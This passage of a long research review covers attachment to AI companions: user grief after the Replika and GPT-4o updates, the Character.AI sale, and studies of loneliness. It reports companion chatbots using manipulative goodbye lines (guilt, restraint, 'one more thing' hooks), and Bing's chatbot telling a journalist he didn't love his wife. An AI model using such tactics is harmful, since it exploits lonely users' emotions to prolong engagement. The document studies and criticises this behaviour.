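| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
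| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper reports up to 14 times more messages, but from a very small baseline. The most effective line kept people for about 80 extra seconds. Most people who sent another message also repeated that they were leaving.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise to say "one more thing", and the researchers found it in every continued conversation they examined from that group. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, whichever tactic the chatbot used. With tactics other than that promise, anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, which fits short, irritated replies. Many people were polite, even to a chatbot that had tried to restrain them.

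So far, these results offer little support for the idea of caregiving capture. The line that most directly expressed need, "Please don't leave, I need you!", prolonged conversations least of the five, and guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic. Some participants did reassure the chatbot, and one told it, "You take care of yourself too". But they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas's first prediction is about people who are attached.

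A further experiment with 1,160 people compared 5-minute and 15-minute conversations and found that length made no difference. This does not test the prediction either, because the experiment used only the "one more thing" line, which works through curiosity, and because ten extra minutes are unlikely to create an attachment.

### Why companies might want longer goodbyes

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which tend to bring in more when users stay longer or keep coming back. Muldoon and Parke call the result an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". People use the apps to feel less lonely, but a company can profit from users who remain lonely and dependent. Many apps are free but charge for extras such as romantic content, so users can have more reason to pay as they grow more attached. One Reddit user kept renewing a subscription because losing access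 felt unbearable.

Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that a company can also make money by offering something users value. They exclude general-purpose assistants from their argument because companies finance and market those differently.

A companion app earns very little by delaying a single goodbye. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use. At that rate, 80 extra seconds would bring in less than a tenth of a cent. Advertising might raise hourly revenue fivefold, according to the same estimate, but a company would still gain far more by keeping a subscriber for another month.

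Clingy behaviour may have sources other than profit. Language models learn from text that includes many jealous lovers, and some users choose possessive characters. Knox and colleagues cite a well-known conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married journalist that he did not love his wife. Bing was a search product, so a chatbot can produce such messages even when its company isn't selling companionship. But companies can also optimise explicitly for engagement, as Microsoft's developers did with the social chatbot XiaoIce.

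Pressuring users to stay can make them want to leave. As the table shows, people who read the restraint or neglect reply were much more likely to say they would stop using the app. They were also more willing to criticise it to others and to hold the company legally liable. The reply that pressed users to answer increased their wish to leave and to criticise the app, while "You're leaving already?" increased only perceived liability.

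The promise to say "one more thing" did not do reliably worse than the neutral reply on any of these measures, although people still rated it as more manipulative. It was also the most effective at keeping people in the conversation, so a company that watches only for complaints would have little reason to remove it. In a 2026 talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas added that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive a manipulative motive.

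The people who rated these risks were imagining an app they had never used. Someone who has confided in a companion app for a year might be more forgiving of a clingy goodbye, or might resent it but find it harder to leave.

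## What users' grief shows, and whether the bond is attachment

Ainsworth's definition of an affectional bond includes two criteria: no one else can replace the partner, and losing the partner permanently causes grief. Companies have changed or withdrawn chatbots that people had used for months or years, and the users' reactions provide a rough test of both criteria. No experiment has followed users for that long, so these reactions are some of the best evidence about established relationships with AI.

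### Two updates and 54,861 posts

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted with subscribers now replied "let's change the subject". Some users wrote that they felt rejected and heartbroken, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, Luka let users who had joined before February go back to their original companions.

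The second change came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced the new model in advance. Users reportedly found GPT-5 colder and less flattering than GPT-4o.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study of both events by De Freitas and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, made in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else".

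Posts that express loss are better evidence of grief than negative posts in general, because customers also complain when a company takes away something they paid for. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though such terms don't amount to a diagnosis.

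The 2024 preprint, which covers only Replika, helps rule out some other explanations. The share of negative posts barely changed in the same weeks of 2022, and it fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. The removal of erotic roleplay therefore seems to have caused the rise, but the size of the rise is less certain. The preprint's daily averages imply that the share rose from about 25% to 38%, whereas the later study found a rise from 13% to 38%. The two analyses may have classified posts differently.

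The number of posts also rose, from about 93 a day to 374. Upset users may have posted more often, or people who rarely posted may have joined in to protest, so we can't infer what share of users were upset from the higher share of negative posts. Reddit posters are also probably heavier users than most. De Freitas expects the average person to react less strongly, and suspects that both users' circumstances and the design of the apps contribute to the distress.

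### Expected mourning

Two surveys in the preprint compare Replika with other parts of users' lives. In the first, 101 people from Replika forums rated how close they felt to various people and products, how much they could count on each, and how satisfied they were with the relationship. Replika scored above a close friend on all three and below only a close family member. But they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been unusually solitary. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* mentions that users of a general-purpose assistant, by contrast, ranked it below their human relationships.

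In the second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that their companion, a pet and several favourite products had each ceased to exist. They rated how much they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. On a 100-point scale, the combined score averaged 74.8 for a pet, 64.0 for Replika and 46.6 for a favourite brand. Replika also scored above a favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character.

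The same people rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, and here Replika did not differ reliably from a favourite app or car. The participants evidently distinguished mourning from disappointment, which makes it harder to dismiss the reaction to the 2023 update as a customer complaint.

But a score of 46.6 for mourning a brand suggests that some respondents used the word loosely. The survey also asked about an imagined loss, and Replika's chief executive helped recruit respondents through official company channels. It didn't ask about losing a person, so it can't show whether losing an AI companion would feel like losing a friend.

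### The retirement of GPT-4o

After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the model as an option. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that users experienced the loss much like the death of a friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The posts illustrate this reaction but can't show how common it was, because people who join a campaign to save a model are the most likely to feel it.

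OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o in February 2026. In the essay *Abrupt Termination*, a clinician describes a woman who could not eat or sleep and said, "someone I love is being taken away." Many users found the change abrupt even though OpenAI had given notice.

GPT-4o's retirement comes close to the rough test of attachment, in which a company replaces a chatbot with an equally capable and kind one. But GPT-4o's defenders did not see its successors as equally kind. They said that GPT-5.1 and 5.2 lacked its emotion and understanding, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026). Someone who just wanted a warm chatbot would have had the same complaint as someone attached to GPT-4o in particular.

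### The sale of Character.AI

A companion's future can also depend on a bankruptcy court. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license its assets, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a notice on its blog. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims for $20 million.

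The sale still needs court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue, so most users have not lost their companions, but a new owner could change the characters or close the service later. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the bidder's backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors and reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale of users' data. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI has said it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

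Many younger users had already lost their companions because Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended conversations after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. Several users described the ban as "absolute hell". A company can have good reason to end these relationships and still cause distress by how it ends them.

### What users think they have lost

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people make sense of such endings. They used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums and found 86,551 that might describe the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. They then read about 800 of these in rounds, until they found nothing new.

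Many users saw their companion as separate from the software that produced its words. They blamed the company for trapping or damaging it, and some tried to move its "essence" to another service by copying chat logs and descriptions of its personality. One user reported that they had partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini. These users were trying to recover a particular figure, as we would expect from attachment, but they thought it could survive on different software.

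A small minority disagreed. One user had a "family" of characters in GPT-4o and believed that their counterparts in GPT-5 would inherit the memories but would not be the same beings. Users differ on what makes a companion the same individual, so an update that one person experiences as a death may only annoy another.

Whether people thought the change was reversible also affected what they did. Those who hoped to get their companion back often kept trying. One described repeatedly restoring a companion that would "glitch, and die again", and felt addicted to the cycle. Those who thought the loss was final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. The contrast may be less clear, though, because the researchers' summary table lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response to final losses too.

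People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily, even when it hurt. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think this is because they knew who had made the change and what it meant. But people who choose to leave may already be less attached or have more support elsewhere, so giving everyone a button to end the relationship might not have the same effect.

### Planned endings

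Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that no major companion platform has designed an ending for these relationships. They propose four principles and illustrate them with mock-ups of an app whose companion looks like a cloud, because clouds form and disperse.

- **Closure.** The ending should be explicit, and users should be able to choose it. In one mock-up, the app suggests ending the relationship after a user has contacted a friend despite social anxiety.
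- **Restoration.** The app should leave room both to mourn and to move on. This follows a model of bereavement in which people cope by alternating between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives.
- **Practice.** The app should label roleplay as fiction and present it as rehearsal for dealing with people.
- **Relatedness.** Throughout, the companion should direct users towards human relationships.

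According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum, the paper also recommends that companies give notice of changes, phase companions out gradually, let users export readable chats and assess the psychological effects of major updates beforehand.

Nobody has tested these designs with users, and some of the ideas may conflict. An exported chat history could be a keepsake, but people also use it to rebuild a companion elsewhere, so it could prolong the attempts at repair that a clear ending should stop. In another mock-up, the companion proposes the ending, which a user might take as rejection. The retirement of GPT-4o suggests that notice alone isn't enough for everyone.

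### Grief or withdrawal

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of the literature, found the same kind of distress. The reviewers screened 977 records and included 14 studies of users whose companion had changed or disappeared. Users reported separation distress, depressive symptoms and isolation, and often spoke of death. The reviewers conclude only that these reactions have "descriptive similarities" to a breakup or to grief that other people don't recognise. They rated 13 of the studies as high in quality, but they judged each study by the standards of its own method, so a highly rated interview study can still provide little evidence about causes.

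Addiction researchers can interpret the same reactions differently. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the distress after Replika removed erotic roleplay to withdrawal, but *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

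Posts written after a loss can't show whether users were in withdrawal from a rewarding activity or grieving for a particular companion, because both would lead to distress and efforts to regain access. Another chatbot offering the same activity should relieve withdrawal, but it should help much less with grief. Removing erotic roleplay took away an activity and changed the companion's character at the same time.

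### The four markers

De Freitas's paper on hyper-attachment, as the HBS AI Institute summarises it, finds evidence for all four markers of attachment in people's relationships with AI companions. The evidence is much better for some markers than for others.

There is moderate evidence that users try to keep their AI companions close. In a study of 14 Replika users that De Freitas cites, people made the companion part of routines such as lunch or bedtime, and some may have talked to it for hours. Of the 52 people whom Chen and colleagues interviewed about their emotional bonds with AI, 10 said they would retrain it from scratch if it became unavailable. That willingness is better evidence than frequent use, which may be just habit. A study described in Petrova (2025), *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, found that users' bonds rested more on habit and trust than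 on deep emotion.

**Distress at separation** is the best supported feature of attachment. The evidence includes the reactions to updates and the rising sadness at the end of each week in Kirk's trial. In Chen's interviews, 33 of the 52 people described negative reactions to losing access or to the AI losing its memory, although the interviewers had asked how they would feel if it forgot them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. These findings show that such losses distress some people, but not whether another equally warm chatbot would console them.

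The evidence that people use chatbots as a safe haven is moderate. Many people, including 20 of Chen's interviewees, say they turn to a chatbot when upset. But participants in the experiment with the robot Travis answered questions only about imagined stress, and researchers have not shown that adults under real stress prefer their own companion to another chatbot, or that it calms them more.

The evidence that companions serve as a **secure base**, giving users confidence they can use elsewhere, is weak. In the study of chatbot "deaths", one user came close to describing this in a single Reddit post. The companion had helped the user realise they were transgender and gave them the confidence to come out and begin transitioning. The user then chose to leave the companion behind.

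Surveys give little evidence of whether people use a chatbot as a secure base, the marker that most clearly distinguishes a bond that supports independence from one that keeps people close. About 39% of participants in a study by Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio saw AI as a constant, dependable presence, according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*. But a person can regard a chatbot as dependable without acting more boldly because of it.

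### A review that found neither attachment nor addiction

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined what 12 original studies had measured, whatever terms the studies used. Their critical review appeared in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, and Dolan reported on it on 2 December 2026. For attachment, they required the four markers of the strict definition. For addiction, they looked for signs such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. They found that people can form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies did not establish either attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

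In a survey of students who used Replika, ninety percent reported moderate to high social support from it. That is evidence of comfort and perhaps of companionship, but it doesn't establish attachment, because someone can feel supported by a chatbot and hardly notice when it is gone.

Twelve studies failed to demonstrate attachment, but this does not show that attachment is absent. The review also has other limits. It covers work from 2010 to 2025, so it leaves out the mourning study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It includes robots, scripted chatbots and newer generative ones, though the reviewers tried to keep these separate. The records of their original database search had not survived, so they went back to check each included study and describe the final set as non-exhaustive.

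The disagreement with De Freitas is partly about how he combines evidence from different studies for different markers of attachment. This evidence makes attachment plausible, but the users who seek closeness may not be the same ones who find comfort. To meet the definition, the same person would have to show all four markers towards the same companion. On present evidence, some users' bonds can fairly be called "attachment-like", but a stronger label would be premature.

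What helps a user could depend on whether the bond is an addiction or an attachment. Someone addicted to an activity may need to cut down on it, while someone grieving for a companion may need a clear ending and other people to turn to. Distress after a loss can be serious in either case.

### What the scales measure

Researchers have also written questionnaires to measure these bonds, but high scores on different questionnaires may not mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues developed the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) and compared it with four earlier approaches, by Yang and Oshio, by Hu and colleagues, by Kasturiratna and Hartanto, and by Jaime Banks.

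| Scale | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Yang and Oshio (2025) | Attachment anxiety and avoidance towards AI |
| Hu and colleagues (2025) | The four markers of attachment |
| Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) | Emotional closeness, social substitution (using AI in place of people), and moral regard for AI |
| Banks (2026) | The quality of companionship with a machine |
| HAABI (2026) | Emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy |

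Yang and Oshio's scale describes how someone approaches closeness with AI, which doesn't by itself establish that the person has a bond. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* reports that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed their 15 questions in five studies with 1,259 people. Their scale includes social substitution, so it partly measures a possible consequence of the bond. Only Hu's scale is designed to measure all four markers, but it still relies on people's own reports.

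Chen and colleagues based their questionnaire on what users said, not on attachment theory. They turned themes from their 52 interviews into questions and tested the questions on 673 Chinese users, most of whom used general-purpose assistants. They then used statistical analysis to cut the list to 20 questions in four groups. One group measures emotional realism, the sense that the connection is genuine, which a person may have while knowing that the AI is a program. Another measures emotional investment, which means confiding in the AI and sharing things with it.

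The scale, which runs from 1 to 5, distinguishes types of user well. People who saw AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who saw it as a confidant 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative 4.17. Scores correlated more strongly with the share of conversations that were emotional (.44) than with daily time spent with the AI (.27), which supports distinguishing a bond from frequent use.

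But none of the four groups of questions measures a secure base, and one measures romantic intimacy, which attachment does not require. HAABI scores correlated at .54 with attachment anxiety towards AI. A person who felt secure about a companion might worry little about losing it and so score lower on separation anxiety, even if the bond were strong. Chen and colleagues also dropped all the reverse-worded questions, where agreement indicated a weaker bond, because those questions grouped together statistically. Without them, people who tend to agree with any statement may score too high.

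The HAABI therefore suits its stated purpose of measuring emotional bonds with AI without assuming that they are attachments, but it can't show whether they are.

### What a decisive study would need

The first requirement is to recruit people before they have a companion and measure them repeatedly for months. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study of older adults and a robot, the researchers expected attachment to grow with exposure, but on average it did not change. Two participants became highly attached at the start and remained so. Someone who surveyed them only at the end could have wrongly concluded that their attachment came from months of contact.

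The study would also have to test whether the companion was replaceable. After several months, researchers could randomly assign some users to keep their companion and others to switch to a new one with the same warmth, ability and knowledge of their lives, but presented as a different individual. If users missed the old companion even though independent judges found no difference in the quality of the replies, their bond would be to a particular figure. Users disagree about what makes a companion the same, so researchers would need to vary its presented identity separately from the underlying model.

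To test for a safe haven, the researchers would have to cause real but mild stress, for example by asking people to give a speech to unfriendly judges. They could then have each participant talk to their own companion, an unfamiliar but equally warm one, or a friend, or sit quietly. Heart rate and stress hormones would show whether participants' own companions calmed them more than the unfamiliar ones did. In a separate trial, participants could choose whom to turn to, since people attached to a companion should prefer it as well as find relief in it.

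To test whether a companion serves as a secure base, researchers would need to measure what users do away from the app. They could ask participants to name something difficult they wanted to do, such as applying for a job or making up with a relative, and see whether those with access to their companion were more likely to do it, not just to feel more confident after a chat.

Following users over a long period would help separate ordinary grief from something more worrying. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes that difficulty adapting when one particular AI relationship changes may predict lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, not a new disorder. A study could test it by measuring both before a change and checking how users were doing weeks or months later.

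Taking a companion away from someone who relies on it could do harm, so an ethics committee might allow only short, announced interruptions. Studying the changes that companies already make to their models could be safer. If a company released an update in stages and randomly chose which consenting users received it first, researchers could compare them with those still waiting. This would show how the change affected ordinary users as well as those who post about it.

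## Effects on loneliness, well-being and time with other people

A bond with a chatbot could leave someone better or worse off, whether or not it counts as attachment. Most research on this measures loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. Loneliness doesn't depend only on how much time people spend with others, so researchers ask people how they feel and measure that time separately.

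In experiments lasting minutes, companion chatbots relieved loneliness, but surveys lasting a year suggest that people who use chatbots more become lonelier. The experiments measured how lonely people felt just after a chat that researchers had assigned to them, whereas the surveys measured how lonely people were in general, among people who chose how much to chat.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

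De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked online participants to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some talked to Jessie, a companion running on GPT-3, and others to the same chatbot posing as a human. The rest talked to another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. All participants answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment, both before and after the 15 minutes.

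A later experiment with 1,381 people used GPT-4 for three chatbots. The first was Jessie, now instructed to be caring. The second was a formal assistant that helped with any topic but gave no emotional responses. The third could only do basic grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

| Activity | Loneliness before (0–100) | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
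| Companion chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| **Later experiment** | | | |
| Companion chatbot | 36.3 | 27.5 | −8.7 |
| Formal assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | −2.1 |
| Basic tool | 36.6 | 37.1 | +0.5 (not significant) |

The companion's effect was small by the usual convention, at 0.25 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.30 in the later one. It was about as large as the effect of talking to another person, though that person was a stranger doing the same paid task.

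The advantage over YouTube is less certain. Only 54 people in the analysis talked to the chatbot that didn't pose as a human, and 37 watched videos. When participants rated how much lonelier and less connected the activity had left them, the averages were close: 34.5 for the chatbot and 36.8 for YouTube, compared with 63.7 for doing nothing. The figure for the chatbot posing as a human is even less certain, because most people didn't believe it was human and the figure comes only from the 32 who did.

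People who answer the same questions about loneliness before and after chatting with an AI companion can guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that measured loneliness only afterwards, and people who had used the companion still reported less loneliness than other participants.

They explain the relief mainly by "feeling heard", which is close to what Reis and Shaver meant by perceived responsiveness. On a 100-point scale of how heard they felt, people rated the companion 70.6, the formal assistant 24.9 and the basic tool 11.5. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than how competent the chatbots seemed.

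The analysis can't prove that feeling heard caused the relief, since participants rated both at the same time and people who felt less lonely may have judged the chatbot more kindly. But the companion and the formal assistant ran on the same model, so the companion must have reduced loneliness more because of how it behaved and how the researchers presented it.

### Why the relief does not build up

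In a week-long experiment from the same paper, 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group of 362 only rated their loneliness once a day. On average, each chat lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 points, and the drop was similar on the second and seventh days.

The relief does not seem to have accumulated, since that would have left people less lonely than the control group before each chat. Their average before a chat was 36.6, no better overall than the control group's scores of 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, possibly because a daily questionnaire felt like someone checking in, and the gap between them did not widen. The abstract of the 2026 published version, also called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, describes the reductions as "momentary".

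A trial at the University of British Columbia tested whether two weeks of daily texting with a chatbot would affect loneliness. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities. One group texted Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Another group texted a first-year student they did not know, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

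Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, which is the kind of immediate benefit De Freitas found, but it did not carry over into how lonely they felt in general. De Freitas also reports in a 2026 paper on hyper-attachment that AI companions relieve loneliness more than journaling does in the short term.

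Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy can't explain its failure. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to give support to feel that they matter. In the conversations, students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. If Li is right, a companion that seemed to need its user might relieve loneliness better than Sam did, though the trial did not test this. Such a benefit would make some of the manipulative features of companion apps harder to judge.

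There are simpler explanations too. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the paired students had met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. The human partners were potential friends, whereas the stranger in De Freitas's experiment was someone to talk to for 15 minutes.

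Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so they had limited room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks companions could still be valuable for people with fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated older adults.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a slightly longer trial with a commercial product. For 21 days, 183 US-based online participants either chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. Replika had no reliable overall effect on loneliness, relationships or a broader measure of social health. But if the groups were equal in size, a trial this small could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones after adjustment for starting scores. The trial therefore rules out a large effect over three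 weeks, but a modest effect remains possible.

The overall result may also hide differences between people. Those who wanted more social connection at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. Participants rated this impact on a scale from harmful to helpful, and the main measure was how far their rating was from the neutral midpoint, so a larger impact could be either harmful or helpful. The researchers did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, so these results don't establish that seeing it as more humanlike caused the larger reported impact.

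Kirk's month-long steering trial fits the same picture, since warm and cool chatbots left users with almost identical average mental health.

### What a month of ChatGPT changed

The 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which supplied Shi's data on preferred confidants, also measured loneliness and dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned each of the 981 participants one of three ways to talk to ChatGPT:

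- text
- a neutral voice with a professional manner
- an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.

They also randomly assigned personal, non-personal or open topics. For example, they might ask people to reflect on what they were most grateful for (personal) or to discuss how historical events had shaped technology (non-personal).

Across all groups, people were very slightly less lonely at the end of the month and socialised very slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both.

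In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that, after adjustment for time spent, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. They also reported that people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could discuss anything. In a revision that October, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

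The earlier differences are less trustworthy because they were adjusted for time spent. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore a typical voice user or a keener than average text user, depending on their group. The adjustment compares these different kinds of people, which undoes the benefit of random assignment. If keener users tend to be lonelier, the adjustment would make text look worse than it is.

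The groups differed in how many attunement cues they received. An automated analysis classed 47% of ChatGPT's messages as empathetic in the text condition, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral voice. These differences had no clear effect on loneliness or dependence, which suggests that the number of such cues matters little on average at about five minutes of use a day. But text and voice differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only indirect.

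### Heavy use is a different kind of evidence

Fang and colleagues found that the time people chose to spend with the chatbot was more closely related to their outcomes than the condition they were in. Participants averaged between 1 and 28 minutes a day. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations held after adjustment for participants' starting levels, and the association with dependence was the strongest.

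Starting levels were still by far the best predictor of final levels. People who had used companion apps before, or who had more trust in ChatGPT, tended to end up more dependent on ChatGPT. People more prone to becoming attached to others tended to end up lonelier.

None of these patterns comes from random assignment. If someone's relationship broke down in the second week, they might talk to ChatGPT more, see friends less and be lonelier at the end, without ChatGPT having caused any of it. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not account for this, because the break-up came later. The results are equally compatible with heavy use doing harm.

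Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, examined how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. They used automated classifiers so that no human had to read the conversations, and searched more than three million of them for signs such as loneliness, affection or reliance on the model for emotional support. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who were among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

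Most people in the analysis used ChatGPT for fairly neutral or practical purposes, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Power users were also slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey appeared as an optional pop-up on the website, so those who answered may not be typical.

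This concentration helps explain why average effects can be close to zero. If 3% of users lost half a standard deviation of well-being and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.015 standard deviations. A trial with 981 people could not detect such a small change, even though the loss would be serious for the users affected.

Comparing the platform with the trial also shows how much people's choice of voice or text affects the results. On the platform, most of the classifiers detected emotional content three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where researchers decided who got voice, text conversations were more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation may prefer to speak, and much everyday text use is for work. The platform data alone could easily have given the impression that voice makes conversations emotional.

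### Loneliness over a year

Most trials have lasted a month or less, but people may talk to companion chatbots for years. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. They surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times about their chatbot use and loneliness (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*), which let them examine whether a change in one preceded a change in the other.

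Increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection, but feeling less connected predicted a later increase in chatbot use.

The two results could both be right. People's answers to a question about isolation may change after a few bad weeks, whereas their general sense of connection may take longer than a year to weaken. The first result could also be a chance finding from testing more than one measure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) was less careful, answering "a pretty clear no" to whether chatbots make people less lonely.

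The Star also reports that the researchers tracked major life events, such as a break-up or a move, to check that these did not account for the results. This addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, but it would miss slower changes, such as losing touch with friends or becoming depressed.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) found the reverse association in a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. At an average level of human contact, users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. The difference was 1.6 points among people with relatively few social ties and 0.7 among those with many. Among users, however, those more dependent on AI were lonelier.

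This is consistent with companions helping isolated people, but the difference is suspiciously large. At about 0.7 standard deviations, it is more than twice the relief De Freitas found immediately after a chat. Because the survey measured everything at one time, the difference may instead reflect that older people who take up a chatbot are more outgoing or have more help from relatives. The researchers adjusted for education, health and confidence with smartphones, among other things, but not for how lonely people were before they started using a chatbot.

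The role of social ties is also unsettled. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. In the Guangzhou survey, people with few ties appeared to benefit most. Both findings could be true, because the Guangzhou survey compared users with non-users. People with few ties who use AI companions can be better off than similar non-users but still worse off than other users.

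### Time with other people on Character.AI

The best-known worry about AI companionship is that it displaces time with other people. To look for this effect, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how much chatting was part of users' daily lives, how much users relied on chatbots for companionship and how much they disclosed, as well as their well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

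People who chatted more intensively with the chatbots at the start were more likely to still be chatting a year later. They also used the chatbots more for companionship and disclosed more to them, whatever their original reason for using the app. People who used the chatbots more at follow-up had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

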